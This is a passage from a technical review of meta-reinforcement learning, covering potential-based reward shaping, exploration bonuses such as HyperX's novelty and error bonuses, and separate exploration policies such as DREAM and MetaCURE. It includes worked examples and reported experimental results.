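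Shaping can help only while the critic's value estimates are inaccurate. If the critic of the robot 10 units from its goal initially assigns every state a value of zero, a step towards the goal looks worth 1.09 and standing still looks worth 0.1, so the actor learns to approach the goal before it has ever succeeded. If successes still don't come, the critic gradually learns that a state at distance d has a shaped value of d. The step then looks worth 1.09 + 0.99 × 9 − 10 = 0 and standing still looks worth 0.1 + 0.99 × 10 − 10 = 0, so shaping no longer favours approaching the goal.

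Wiewiora proved a precise version of this in 2003, which Bahrpeyma summarises. For Q-learning with a table of values, adding a potential difference to the reward is equivalent to starting the table at the potential Φ instead of zero, provided the agent chooses actions by comparing their values within a state. Potential-based shaping therefore acts like a good initial guess, which can lead an agent to its first success only if it does so before the critic's updates erase it.

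### Information and opportunity

The theorem leaves the choice of potential open. To guide it, Lidayan and colleagues divide the value of a situation into two parts. Let V*(s, h) be the expected return of the optimal explorer in state s after history h, and let h₀ be the history of an agent that has learned nothing yet. Then

V*(s, h) = [V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀)] + V*(s, h₀).

The bracketed term is the value of information, or how much better the explorer can do from this state because of what it has learned. The last term is the value of opportunity, or the state's value to an explorer that had learned nothing.

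The paper uses the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed to illustrate the value of learning. Eating the weed gives a reward of 21 per step. A nearby bush has a 0.1 probability of giving 150 per step and otherwise gives nothing, and each move between the plants gives a reward of −5. With γ = 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420, moving to the bush and staying there regardless is worth 280, and moving to the bush but returning if it is empty is worth 600. An algorithm that compares only fixed plans would never leave the weed, because it does not account for the option to change plans after seeing the bush.

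In the three-goal example, the value of information depends on which guess has failed. With no information, the robot's best chance of success on a second guess is 0.4. After a failure at −1, the goal is at 1 with probability 2/3, so the failure raises that chance by 0.27. After a failure at the centre, the two ends are equally likely, so the failure raises it by only 0.1. A potential that counted the places visited would give both failures the same value.

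Lidayan and colleagues use this division to explain why some extra rewards help and others mislead the agent. Information gain, the bonus VIME is based on, is already a potential difference when γ = 1, with a potential that measures how certain the agent is about its environment. The bonus helps when that knowledge can raise the return, but it distracts the agent when the environment is full of irrelevant things to learn.

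They class rewards for approaching a goal as a signal of opportunity, but they assume the agent can see the goal from the start. The goals in the MAESN and PEARL experiments were hidden. The distance to a hidden goal measures how good the robot's position is for someone who knows where the goal is. This can differ from both the position's value as an opportunity and the value of what the robot has learned. In the three-goal example, a robot that guesses the centre first is closer to the goal on average but learns less from a wrong guess.

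### Speed and convergence

The theorem establishes which agents are best under the shaped reward, but it does not guarantee that training will be faster or that the meta-learner will find the best agent.

Lidayan and colleagues found an example of safe but useless shaping in Mountain Car, a standard single-task problem. A car in a valley must reach a flag on one slope, but first has to build momentum by driving up the opposite slope. The reward is −1 per step, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. They trained PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, with several extra rewards based on how far the car was from the valley's lowest point.

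Rewarding this displacement directly got the car further up the slopes early in training, but the car later learned to avoid the flag to keep collecting the extra reward. Using displacement as an ordinary potential left the optimal policy unchanged, but learning was no faster than without shaping. The paper suggests this was because the car lost too much reward whenever it rolled back down, which it has to do to gain speed. A third extra reward used the greatest displacement so far, smoothed over time, as the potential. This doesn't penalize rolling back, and the car learned to reach the flag sooner without later learning to avoid it.

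That last potential depends on the history of the entire training run, and a separate theorem covers this case. The policy an ordinary RL algorithm produces for one task stays close to optimal in the long run if the potential is bounded and never decreases. Such a potential must eventually level off, after which it gives almost no advantage to any policy. Meta-RL doesn't need this restriction, because the meta-learner compares strategies over complete trials.

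Adding a constant b to the potential Φ changes each shaping reward by −(1 − γ)b. This doesn't affect the ranking of policies, but it can change how fast an agent learns. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a well-chosen shift makes shaping more effective in grid worlds and in deep RL on Mountain Car and a pole-balancing task. How well an agent can use the shaping rewards depends on its initial value estimates and the task's own rewards.

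The robot at distance 10 shows why. With minus the distance as potential and γ = 0.99, a step of 0.1 away from the goal earns 0.99 × (−10.1) + 10 = 0.001, a positive reward for moving the wrong way. If the designer adds 10 to the potential, the same step earns −0.099 and a step of 0.1 towards the goal earns +0.099. But the correction is exact only at this distance. Closer to the goal, small steps towards it can earn negative rewards, and further away, small steps in the wrong direction still earn positive ones. The same paper shows that continuous potentials have this kind of limitation in general.

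Lidayan and colleagues prove that an agent within some margin of the best shaped return is within the same margin of the best true return. This is useful once training has produced a good agent, but a meta-learner can still converge to a poor one. The constant shift also preserves the ranking among agents that cannot explore optimally, such as those limited to posterior sampling. The result is less informative about parts of a system that optimise something other than return, such as PEARL's encoder, which trains on the critic's errors.

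In an August 2026 review, Bahrpeyma also warns about replay buffers, which PEARL and MELD both use. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that potentials may change during training if each step earns γ times the new potential of the state the agent enters minus the old potential of the state it leaves. A program that stores a step and later updates only one of these two terms breaks the cancellation. Updating both terms with the current potential restores the standard form, but the critic's learning problem then changes slightly whenever the potential does. The theorems do not cover how well a neural network learns under these changes.

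The review also distinguishes rewards added to the task reward from rewards that replace it and from relabelling. The potential-based theorems apply directly only to added rewards. MAESN's distance reward was used without a success reward, so it was a replacement and the theorems don't directly cover it. They don't cover hindsight relabelling either. Both methods worked in the experiments, but this is an empirical result about those tasks.

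### Shaping functions learned for new tasks

MAESN and MELD use a hand-designed shaped reward during meta-training and remove it at test time. Other work instead meta-learns the shaping function, which the agent then uses to learn new tasks faster.

Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, began by asking which potential would be ideal for a single task. Their answer is the optimal value function V*. The expected shaped reward for action a in state s is then

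E[ r + γV*(s′) ] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − maxₐ′ Q*(s, a′),

where Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. This is zero for the best action and negative for every other, so the agent can recognise a mistake at once without waiting for the consequences.

V* is unknown for an unsolved task, so Zou and colleagues learn an approximation from related tasks. Their network splits its Q estimate into a state value and an advantage for each action. As in MAML, the network takes a gradient step on each training task, and meta-training then moves the shared starting parameters towards the updated ones. On a new task, the state value serves as the potential, either unchanged or with further updates as the agent learns. The tasks need to share states but not actions. The learned function also helped a different RL algorithm from the one used to train it.

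*HMRL* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to tasks from several environments. The method first translates each environment's states into a common description, such as a small map that represents mazes of different sizes. The potential takes this description as input and learns to predict the average return from each point. A new agent can use the potential without the meta-trained policy.

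These methods largely fail to solve the problem of starting meta-training on sparse rewards, because they learn their potentials from the values or returns of the training tasks and so need some successes first. They are most useful when training tasks are easier or more plentiful than the target task.

A potential learned by averaging value over tasks can also mislead the robot when the goal is hidden. In the three-goal example, suppose that each unit of distance multiplies the value of reaching the goal by 0.9. The average value is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.92 at the centre, and 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.904 at either end, so the potential would draw the robot towards the centre, as the distance reward did. With the final potential set to zero, it could not change which guess is best, but early in training it would steer the robot towards the wrong guess.

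## HyperX: novelty bonuses during meta-training

Gupta and colleagues named exploration bonuses as a possible substitute for shaping but did not try one during meta-training. Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues (2021) tried one in *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, HyperX, meta-trains on the sparse reward itself and gives the agent a bonus for reaching new hyper-states, which combine the state of the environment with the agent's belief about its task.

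### VariBAD: a policy that reads its own belief

HyperX adds its bonuses to VariBAD, a method for approximating Bayes-optimal exploration that Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues introduced in *VariBAD* (2019). VariBAD represents each task by a latent variable m. A recurrent encoder takes the agent's experience so far, written τ:t, and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution q(m | τ:t). This distribution is the belief bₜ, and the policy chooses actions based on the state and the belief.

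A decoder then uses m to predict the rewards and states of the whole trial, including steps the agent has not yet taken. At each step t, the encoder and decoder train to maximise

E[ log p(τ:T | m) ] − KL( q(m | τ:t) ‖ q(m | τ:t−1) ),

where T is the last step of the trial. The first term measures how well the decoder predicts, and the second penalises changes to the belief that do not improve its predictions. Because the targets include the future, the encoder has to record failures, just as MELD's belief does in order to predict the shaped reward.

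As in MELD, the policy's gradients do not reach the encoder, and the agent does not need the decoder at meta-testing. Hoppmann and Scholz describe VariBAD as a combination of RL² and PEARL, since it updates at every step like RL² and represents uncertainty explicitly like PEARL. VariBAD's policy can behave differently when it is uncertain because it receives the whole belief distribution, while PEARL's policy receives a single sample.

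The *VariBAD* experiments include a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal, where each episode lasts 15 steps. The agent searched the possible cells systematically. From the third episode onwards, it did as well as an agent that knew where the goal was. Exact Bayes-optimal search reached that level in the second episode, and posterior sampling needed six episodes. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) adds planning to this kind of belief learning and reports better sample efficiency and shorter running times than earlier methods.

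VariBAD has no mechanism for finding rewards that random behaviour misses. If every reward in training is the same, the decoder can predict them all without knowing the task, so the belief has no information about the task to encode.

### Familiar places and new beliefs

A common novelty bonus gives the agent a reward of 1/√n on its nth visit to a state. In meta-RL, however, the value of a state depends on the information the agent has when it gets there.

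Suppose a reward lies at either the left or the right end of a corridor. The agent has visited the right end 9,999 times in training, but only three of those visits came after it had found the left end empty, which is the behaviour it needs to learn. On the next such visit, a bonus of 1/√n is 1/√10,000 = 0.01 if n counts every visit to the right end, but 1/√4 = 0.5 if n counts only visits made with the belief that the left end is empty.

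Beliefs are continuous, so the agent never has exactly the same one twice and HyperX cannot count how often each occurs. It instead uses random network distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). RND starts with a target network whose weights are random and never change. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's output on everything the agent has encountered. Its error is small for inputs similar to those it has trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones, so the error measures novelty.

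HyperX applies this to the state and belief together:

r_hyper(sₜ, bₜ) = ‖ f(sₜ, bₜ) − g(sₜ, bₜ) ‖²,

where g is the fixed target and f the predictor. The predictor trains on data from all tasks.

This bonus is useful only if the belief reflects the task. Early in training, the encoder's output barely does, so the novelty of a state-belief pair is mostly the novelty of the state. The agent uses up the bonus on states whose importance the belief model cannot yet represent, and by the time it can, those states are no longer novel.

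Zintgraf and colleagues therefore add a second bonus, equal to the decoder's error on the reward and state that the agent has just observed:

r_error(rₜ, sₜ) = −E[ log p(rₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ, m) + log p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, m) ],

where m comes from the current belief. If only the rewards differ between tasks, HyperX uses only the reward term.

The encoder has already received rₜ and sₜ when it computes this belief, so a trained model can make the error very small. Suppose a place gives a reward in half the tasks. A decoder that ignores the belief assigns either outcome a probability of ½, and the bonus is −log ½ = 0.69. Once the encoder has learned to record rₜ in the belief, the probability of the actual outcome approaches 1 and the bonus approaches 0. The second bonus thus keeps the agent collecting data in places where tasks differ until the belief model can distinguish them.

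During meta-training, the policy maximises the return from

r + λ_h r_hyper + λ_e r_error.

Both bonuses should shrink as the predictor and the belief model improve, but HyperX also reduced their weights, λ_h and λ_e, during training. Neither bonus has the potential-difference form that guarantees the optimal policy stays the same, so a remaining bonus could make the agent keep exploring at meta-testing when it should be collecting reward.

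### Climbing the mountain

In the first test, Treasure Mountain, a treasure lies somewhere on a circle of radius 1. The agent starts at the bottom of the circle and has 100 steps. It can walk around the circle until it finds the treasure, or climb a mountain in the middle and see the treasure's coordinates from the top. Each step at the treasure gives a reward of 10. Steps elsewhere give about -5, and steps on the mountain give up to 0.5 less than that.

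With steps of length 0.1, walking round the circle takes about 30 steps on average, while climbing to the top and then going straight to the treasure takes about 18. Each step saved is worth 15 points, so the mountain route gains about 180 points before discounting, and the climb itself loses only about 2 extra points. But the agent gets this gain only after it has learned to interpret the coordinates and remember them on the way down, and until then climbing only lowers its return.

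VariBAD, RL² and a method by Humplik and colleagues that trains its belief model on the treasure's true position learned to walk round the circle in all ten training runs. HyperX learned to climb the mountain in all ten. It first learned to search the circle, then discovered the top of the mountain and stayed there because the belief model's error was high. Its return fell during this phase, before it learned to use what it saw.

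Each part of HyperX mattered. With only the error bonus, the agent learned to climb in seven of ten runs. With only the novelty bonus on states and beliefs, it always settled for the circle, as did VariBAD with a novelty bonus on states alone.

*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains more generally why agents like RL² struggle here. They have difficulty learning exploration that takes many steps and looks nothing like the behaviour that later earns reward. An agent that walks round the circle is unlikely, by randomly varying its actions, to climb and then use what it learned to guide its descent.

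### Going back to a room already searched

The second test isolates the benefit of including beliefs. Corridors connect three small rooms in a row. The first goal, in the middle room, gives a reward of 1 per step and unlocks a second goal in one of the outer rooms, which gives 10 per step. Reaching the second goal unlocks a third in the middle room, which gives 100. The agent has 50 steps and observes only its position, so it cannot see which goals are unlocked.

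VariBAD found the first goal and stayed there. With a state-novelty bonus, it went on to the second and stayed there. HyperX found all three, though each method was run only three times. A state-novelty bonus gives the agent little reward for returning to the middle room from the second goal, because the room is already familiar. HyperX still rewards the return because its bonus also depends on the agent's belief, which has changed by then.

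The clearest numbers come from an experiment in which a simulated cheetah has to run either forwards or backwards. It receives no directional reward until it is more than 5 units from its starting point, and each task lasts 200 steps. A good agent runs far enough in one direction to find out whether it is correct, and turns round if it is not. VariBAD, RL² and PEARL all failed, as did two methods that adapt by gradient steps.

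In this task the true belief is easy to calculate, because it stays at 50:50 until the agent leaves the central zone and then becomes certain. Zintgraf and colleagues could therefore train an agent that received the exact belief, which separates exploring during training from learning to infer the task. The table shows average returns at meta-testing.

| Agent | No novelty bonus | Novelty of states | Novelty of states and beliefs |
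|---|---|---|---|
| Exact belief supplied | −3.0 | 639 | 824 |
| RL² | −0.7 | 463 | 477 |
| VariBAD | −1.1 | not reported | 462 |
| VariBAD with the error bonus | −0.7 | not reported | 820 (HyperX) |

Even an agent with a perfect belief learned nothing without a bonus, so better inference cannot replace exploration during meta-training. A bonus for new beliefs also failed on its own, with a return of −3.6. The belief does not change inside the central zone, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to move towards the edge. The error bonus fails alone for a similar reason: the rewards inside the zone are the same in both tasks, so the decoder makes no errors there that would earn a bonus.

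A state novelty bonus gets the agent out of the zone but does not reliably teach it to turn round. In the runs the experimenters inspected, agents trained with this bonus came back from the wrong side and stopped in the central zone. An agent that earned about 920 in one direction and nothing in the other would average 460, which is close to several results in the table.

VariBAD's belief model is not essential. Humplik and colleagues' method reached 840 with the state-and-belief bonus, and adding the error bonus raised this only to 850. The method's belief model learns from the true task description, so it becomes informative without the error bonus. Replacing the error bonus with MetaCURE's bonus for identifying the task gave 811 with state-and-belief novelty and 548 with state novelty.

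RL² gained almost nothing from including its hidden state in the bonus. The hidden state mixes task information with everything else the network stores, and RL² has no decoder, so it cannot compute an error bonus.

The last main experiment used the four-legged ant, with goals up to 3 units away and a constant penalty for being more than 1 unit from the goal. HyperX found the goal most often and sometimes searched in an outward spiral. VariBAD also learned to spiral, but less efficiently, while RL² and PEARL reached only goals near the start. Training took 400 million time steps.

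The bonus relied on some knowledge of the task in these robot experiments. The experimenters computed the state part of the novelty bonus from only the cheetah's horizontal position and the ant's position on the plane. They left out joint angles and speeds, which can form many new combinations unrelated to the goal. Choosing those inputs takes less knowledge than writing a distance reward, but it still builds in an assumption about what kind of exploration matters.

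### How the bonus compares with shaping

HyperX shows that bonuses can get meta-training started without shaping. But none of these experiments trains an agent on a shaped reward and tests it on the sparse one, so the paper doesn't show whether agents trained with bonuses explore better or worse than agents trained on a distance reward.

The closest comparison uses three robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. Zintgraf and colleagues trained agents with either the benchmark's dense reward or its success signal, tested each agent with the reward it was trained on, and measured success rates in both cases. On reaching and pushing, VariBAD and HyperX succeeded every time with either reward, so these tasks needed neither shaping nor a bonus.

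Picking up an object and placing it was the only task in this set where the shaped reward mattered. With the dense reward, HyperX averaged 43% success and VariBAD 29%. With the success signal, both averaged 2%, because only one run in twenty learned anything. The novelty bonus therefore did not replace the shaped reward. HyperX's lead with the dense reward is uncertain, since it rests on nine successful runs out of twenty against six for VariBAD. The experimenters suspected that episodes of 150 steps were too short for the agent to explore.

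On the semicircle task, VariBAD could also learn from the sparse reward without a bonus. The episodes lasted 100 steps instead of the usual 20, which gave random movement more chance of finding a goal. In the examples shown, HyperX searched the arc more systematically than VariBAD. The paper's text and figure caption contradict each other about which agent ended with the higher score. Training took 50 million steps, about fifty times as many as PEARL needed with its dense reward and replay buffer.

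A more direct comparison exists for agents that must discover hidden information within an episode, although it is not a meta-RL study. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested five memory networks on an invisible path. Each wrong step sends the agent back to the start, so it must remember the parts of the path it has found. The experimenters added E3B, a novelty bonus that resets every episode and scores only the current observation. They also tried a dense reward for progress along the path and a useless dense reward for stepping on known tiles again. The table gives success rates over ten runs.

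| Memory network | Success reward only | Success and E3B | Reward for progress | Useless dense reward | Useless dense reward and E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% | 18% | 31% | 3% | 18% |
| LSTM | 14% | 17% | 26% | 6% | 18% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% | 34% | 44% | 2% | 34% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 63% | 67% | 2% | 62% |
| RetNet | 16% | 56% | 75% | 7% | 55% |

The good dense reward beat the bonus with every network, and adding E3B to it lowered the success rate of four of the five. The bad dense reward was worse than no shaping, but adding the bonus reversed that loss. On this task, a bonus was therefore safer when the designer was unsure of the shaped reward, but a well-chosen reward worked better without one. The bonus helped GRU and LSTM very little, apparently because they could not retain the information gained by exploring.

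The same study reproduces the difficulty of Treasure Mountain in a simpler form by giving the agent a penalty of 1/128 for each wrong step. An agent that knows the path never incurs this penalty. Every network's success rate fell to zero because the agents learned to stay on tiles they knew to be safe. E3B brought GatedDeltaNet's success rate back to 58%, and a second bonus, NovelD, brought it to 59%, even though NovelD gave only 0.3 times the penalty per step. A bonus can evidently prevent this failure without exceeding the penalty for exploring at every step.

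### Distraction, scale and persistence

Some bonuses attract agents to events that are unpredictable but useless. If an agent earns a bonus for failing to predict its next observation, a television showing random noise will reward it endlessly. Burda and colleagues saw a version of this in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the environment sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. An agent with this kind of bonus moved back and forth between two rooms because it could never predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary. It scored 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent without a bonus and 8,152 for one with RND.

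RND avoids this problem because its predictor learns a fixed, deterministic function of the observation. HyperX's error bonus is more vulnerable to it. In principle, the encoder can record a random event that has just happened, which would reduce the decoder's error to zero. But the latent variable had only 5 to 25 dimensions in the experiments, and the KL term discourages the encoder from using them to store noise, so some error would probably remain in a noisy environment. HyperX's experiments did not include one.

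Even RND has side effects. After collecting every reward it could reliably get, Burda and colleagues' agent kept jumping over a moving skull and passing between laser gates, perhaps because it had rarely experienced such dangerous moments. It also seldom discovered plans that required giving up early rewards. To finish the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to save two keys for the final doors instead of using them on easier doors that give an immediate reward. The bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost reward.

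The size of a bonus is hard to set. HyperX divides its bonuses by a rolling estimate of their standard deviation, but the best λ_h found by a limited search still ranged from 0.1 on the semicircle to 10 in the three-room grid. On the cheetah task, changing the random network's initial weight scale from its default of 10 to 1 or 15 reduced the return from about 820 to 597 and 533, respectively. A learning rate 100 times the default reduced it to 108, whereas lower rates did little harm. Each of these cheetah results averages only three runs.

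Later work describes the same weaknesses. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) identifies two serious drawbacks of RND, the need for proper initialisation and the fading of the bonus over time. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonus more consistent by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution. *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses an external model to rate the novelty of the agent's actions and states, but warns that the benefit still depends on the bonus's content and scale.

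*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a bonus that never ends can also bias the trained policy away from the best one. Rescaling can make this worse, because dividing a shrinking bonus by its recent standard deviation partly cancels its decline. HyperX addresses the problem by lowering the bonus weights over time, but this requires a schedule. On Treasure Mountain, if the bonus had faded while the agent was still sitting at the top and could not yet use the coordinates, the agent would have had no reason to keep climbing.

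Bonuses are unnecessary when random behaviour already finds enough reward. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) studies how agents can learn to explore by maximising task reward alone, and identifies recurring task structure and memory among the conditions. VariBAD's success on sparse reaching and pushing is consistent with this.

### A bonus the user can turn down

Grigsby and colleagues replaced the fading schedule with a setting that users can adjust after training. Their bonus, much like HyperX's, combines novelty within a trial with the prediction error of the network that identifies the environment. During training, they vary a weight α between 0 and 1 and give it to the policy as an input. The agent explores when α is 1 and pursues its current estimate of the task's reward when α is 0. The user can start a new task with a high α and lower it in later episodes.

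One test of this used a five-by-five grid in which each cell gives a different hidden reward. When rewards were sparse, agents that explored first and then exploited did better than agents with α at 0 throughout. On Meta-World, the agent kept moving the robot's gripper to new parts of the table in each episode when set to explore, but largely repeated its first attempt when set to follow rewards.

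Covering the table was not enough to solve the task. When the experimenters introduced a new reward for reaching a hidden target, the agent's success stayed near chance both when it explored and when it followed rewards as it had learned to in training. It kept improving only when it used the rewards it had collected to estimate what the new task rewarded, and then acted on that estimate.

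## DREAM, MetaCURE and First-Explore: training a separate exploration policy

With an exploration bonus, a single policy has to explore and collect reward at once, so designers must decide how much weight to give the bonus and when to remove it. Another possible substitute for shaping is to train one policy to explore and a second to exploit what the first finds, each with its own training signal. Hoppmann and Scholz note that many meta-RL methods use separate networks in this way.

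An agent has to explore well to learn to exploit, and vice versa. Beck and colleagues illustrate this circular dependency with the robot chef, and Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) call it the chicken-and-egg problem in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*. Separate signals for exploration and exploitation are meant to break this dependency.

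### The sign behind the barrier

In one of their tests, an agent in a simulated 3D room has to collect an object of the right shape and colour. An instruction gives the shape, but the colour (blue, red or green) appears only on a sign behind a barrier. The agent gets one exploration episode, whose reward does not count, followed by an exploitation episode. The agent earns 1 for collecting the right object, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none.

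Suppose the agent always picks the right shape. If it also has to guess the colour, its average return is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. The table gives the return for each combination of behaviours.

| Behaviour in the exploitation episode | Agent has read the sign | Agent has not read the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the colour on the sign, or guesses if it doesn't know | 1 | −1/3 |
| Always guesses | −1/3 | −1/3 |
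| Avoids all objects | 0 | 0 |

An agent early in training always guesses, so reading the sign does not change its return, but avoiding all objects raises it from −1/3 to 0. Once the agent has learned to avoid objects, reading the sign still does not change its return. To get a return of 1, it would have to start both reading the sign and using it, and neither change alone raises the return.

This can get worse if the agent happens to read the sign but then exploits badly, because the low return trains it to stop reading signs. Removing the penalty for exploring does not solve the problem, since the exploration episode in this test already has none.

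### DREAM: exploring to recover a code

DREAM, the method of Liu and colleagues, lets the exploiter learn without an explorer by telling it which task it faces. Every training task has a label μ, which can be an arbitrary number. An encoder turns the label into a code z, and the exploitation policy acts on the state and z. The encoder and the exploiter train together to maximise

E[ return on task μ with code z ] − λ I(z; μ),

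where I(z; μ) is the mutual information, a measure of how much the code reveals about the label, and λ is its weight. The penalty makes the encoder drop details that do not raise the return. In a kitchen, the code should keep the positions of the ingredients and lose the colour of the walls.

A decoder q then learns to predict z from the explorer's experience τ. The explorer's reward at step t is

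r_exp = E[ log q(z | τ:t+1) − log q(z | τ:t) ] − c,

so it earns more for a step that makes the right code easier to predict, minus a small cost c for each step. In practice the encoder outputs a point f(μ) with fixed noise around it, and the decoder outputs a guess g(τ). The reward is then the reduction in the squared distance between the two:

r_exp = ‖f(μ) − g(τ:t)‖² − ‖f(μ) − g(τ:t+1)‖² − c.

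These terms telescope over an episode, as potential differences do, but DREAM keeps the final term because the explorer is meant to maximise the accuracy of the final guess.

A grid world from the same paper illustrates this reward. Four coloured buses each go to a different corner, and the agent will later have to reach one of the corners quickly. Which bus goes to which corner varies between tasks, so there are 4! = 24 possible arrangements. With a perfect decoder, the first ride reduces these to 6 and earns log 4 = 1.39. The next two rides earn log 3 = 1.10 and log 2 = 0.69. The first three destinations determine the fourth, so another ride would earn nothing and take time. DREAM's explorer learned to ride three of the four buses.

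The grid also contains grey buses that never help. The label identifies their destinations, which also vary between tasks, so without the information penalty the explorer would earn as much for riding them as for riding the coloured buses. When the experimenters removed the penalty, the explorer rode the grey buses and ran out of time for the coloured ones, and returns fell.

At meta-testing, the agent has no useful label. It explores, the decoder computes a code from its experience, and the exploiter acts on that code. DREAM prepares the exploiter for this by training it on the decoder's codes in every other episode.

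Liu and colleagues prove that optimising these separate objectives yields the same return as knowing the task from the start, if the networks are flexible enough and one exploration episode can reveal everything relevant. PEARL's posterior sampling has no such guarantee. When the colour is known, the best policy is to go straight to the object, so an agent that explores by following such policies never reads the sign, however long it trains.

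### Counting the trials

Liu and colleagues also analyse a problem simple enough to calculate how much experience is saved by separating exploration from exploitation. Each trial has one exploration choice and one exploitation choice. One exploration action reveals the task, and the others reveal nothing. In each task, only one exploitation action earns a reward of 1.

In the general version, each choice is a sequence of H actions with A options at each step, so there are N = Aᴴ possible sequences. There are M = N tasks, and the agent chooses at random during training. In expectation, DREAM needs at most on the order of N log N trials before the explorer is certain to prefer the revealing sequence, while RL² needs at least on the order of N²M log N.

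RL² values an exploration action by the return that follows it. In a one-step problem with eight actions and eight tasks, it can reliably determine the revealing action's value only after choosing both that action and the correct exploitation action in the same trial for every task. For a given task, this happens with probability 1/8 × 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/512 per trial, and covering all eight tasks takes about 1,400 trials on average. DREAM's decoder needs one example of the revealing action and examples of each other action in two different tasks, which takes a few dozen trials.

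The criterion is strict because it requires that no later sequence of chance outcomes could change which action the explorer prefers. RL² can favour the revealing action well before it has solved all eight tasks. But agents rarely choose at random throughout training. If RL² chooses at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently values most, it tries an undervalued revealing action only about once every 8/ε trials, or once in 80 for ε = 0.1. In simulations, less random behaviour slowed RL² and sped up DREAM.

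### Buses, fridges and signs

Liu and colleagues compared DREAM with E-RL², VariBAD and IMPORT, which all learn to explore from later returns. IMPORT also uses task labels in training. They also calculated an upper limit on PEARL's performance by assuming perfect posterior sampling.

On the bus problem, DREAM explored optimally after a million steps of training. E-RL² and IMPORT did no better than an agent that skips exploration and walks to its goal, and VariBAD reached the same level after about three million steps. E-RL² ignores reward during exploration, so the reward lost by exploring cannot explain its failure. In a variant with a map that reveals every bus's destination, DREAM learned to go to the map. PEARL's upper limit stayed below the optimum in both versions.

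A cooking problem tested how well agents handle a task they haven't trained on. Three fridges each hold one of four ingredients, which gives 64 possible kitchens, and the experimenters kept one out of training. In that kitchen, DREAM checked every fridge and earned nearly the best possible return. E-RL² explored the fridges only sometimes, and its returns were 3.8 times lower. The rewards in this problem are not sparse, however, because the agent earns 0.25 for each of four steps, such as picking up an ingredient or putting it in the pot, and loses 0.25 for dropping an ingredient elsewhere.

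In the 3D room, the reward is sparse and the agent sees only 80 by 60 pixel images. DREAM was the only method that learned to read the sign and collect the right object. Agents trained with the methods that learn from later returns never read the sign and avoided all the objects, so they earned roughly zero reward (bottom row of the table). Each result is an average over three training runs. Because there are only three signs, the experiment tests exploration and vision better than it tests generalisation to new tasks.

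On its blog, the Stanford AI Lab describes a version of this experiment in which DREAM's agent observed no rewards while exploring. The other methods failed even when they did observe rewards. Exploring without observing rewards is useful for transfer between rewards, because a change of reward at meta-testing cannot alter the agent's inputs.

### MetaCURE: any information about the task

DREAM's explorer looks only for information that the exploiter can use. *MetaCURE* instead rewards its explorer for anything that helps to identify the task. Two networks predict the next reward and state. One knows the task label κ, and the other knows only the agent's experience so far, c:t. The explorer's bonus is the difference between their log-probabilities for what actually happens:

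r_int = log p(rₜ, sₜ₊₁ | κ, sₜ, aₜ) − log p(rₜ, sₜ₊₁ | c:t, aₜ).

The first visit to a place that gives a reward in half the tasks earns log 2 = 0.69, the same as HyperX's error bonus before its belief model has learned anything. If the reward at that place were random within every task, both networks would assign each outcome a probability of ½ and the bonus would be zero. The explorer therefore has no reason to keep watching random noise. In a navigation task with a noisy region, the average prediction error there was 1.312 even with the label, but the average bonus was −0.006. (The implementation replaces log-probabilities with squared errors.)

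Mutual information is symmetric, so predicting experience from the task and predicting the task from experience measure the same quantity. MetaCURE differs from DREAM mainly in measuring information about the whole label instead of a compressed code. On the bus problem, a perfectly trained MetaCURE explorer would earn log 4 for its first ride on a grey bus, the same as for a coloured one. This is why Liu and colleagues object to such bonuses.

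MetaCURE also adds a weighted task reward to the explorer's bonus, which improved results on a running task. Its exploiter resembles PEARL's and acts on a code that an encoder computes from the explorer's experience. This exploiter can learn to use information only after the explorer has found some, whereas DREAM's can start from the label. But MetaCURE's explorer can learn before the exploiter performs well, which is enough to break the circular dependency between learning to explore and learning to exploit.

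The experimenters trained MetaCURE on sparse rewards throughout, in six families of simulated movement tasks and two from Meta-World. Its final returns, averaged over six training runs, were higher than those of PEARL, VariBAD, RL², E-RL², MAML and several other methods in all six movement families. RL² did well only with the point robot. On the cheetah task, MetaCURE's average return stayed between 108 and 112 when the experimenters varied the learning rate and two of its weights.

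In the cheetah task, the advantage comes from trying many speeds within one episode. The target speed lies between 0 and 3, and the robot earns a reward only within 0.5 of it. The agent has two episodes. If it holds one speed per episode, it can cover the whole range with three speeds (0.5, 1.5 and 2.5). As long as it never repeats a speed that failed, it finds a rewarded speed by the second episode in two tasks out of three. An agent that runs through all the speeds in the first episode, as MetaCURE's does, can run at the right speed in the second every time. MetaCURE learned the same kind of search with a two-legged walker.

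In the Meta-World tasks, a robot arm has to reach a hidden target, in one case around a wall, and earns a reward only for success. Apart from MetaCURE, only PEARL ever succeeded, and it did so much less often. Zintgraf and colleagues, however, found that VariBAD could solve a sparse reaching task every time. VariBAD most likely needed more training than it got in the MetaCURE comparison, since it cannot reuse old experience as MetaCURE and PEARL do. MetaCURE's lead may therefore reflect faster learning as much as better exploration.

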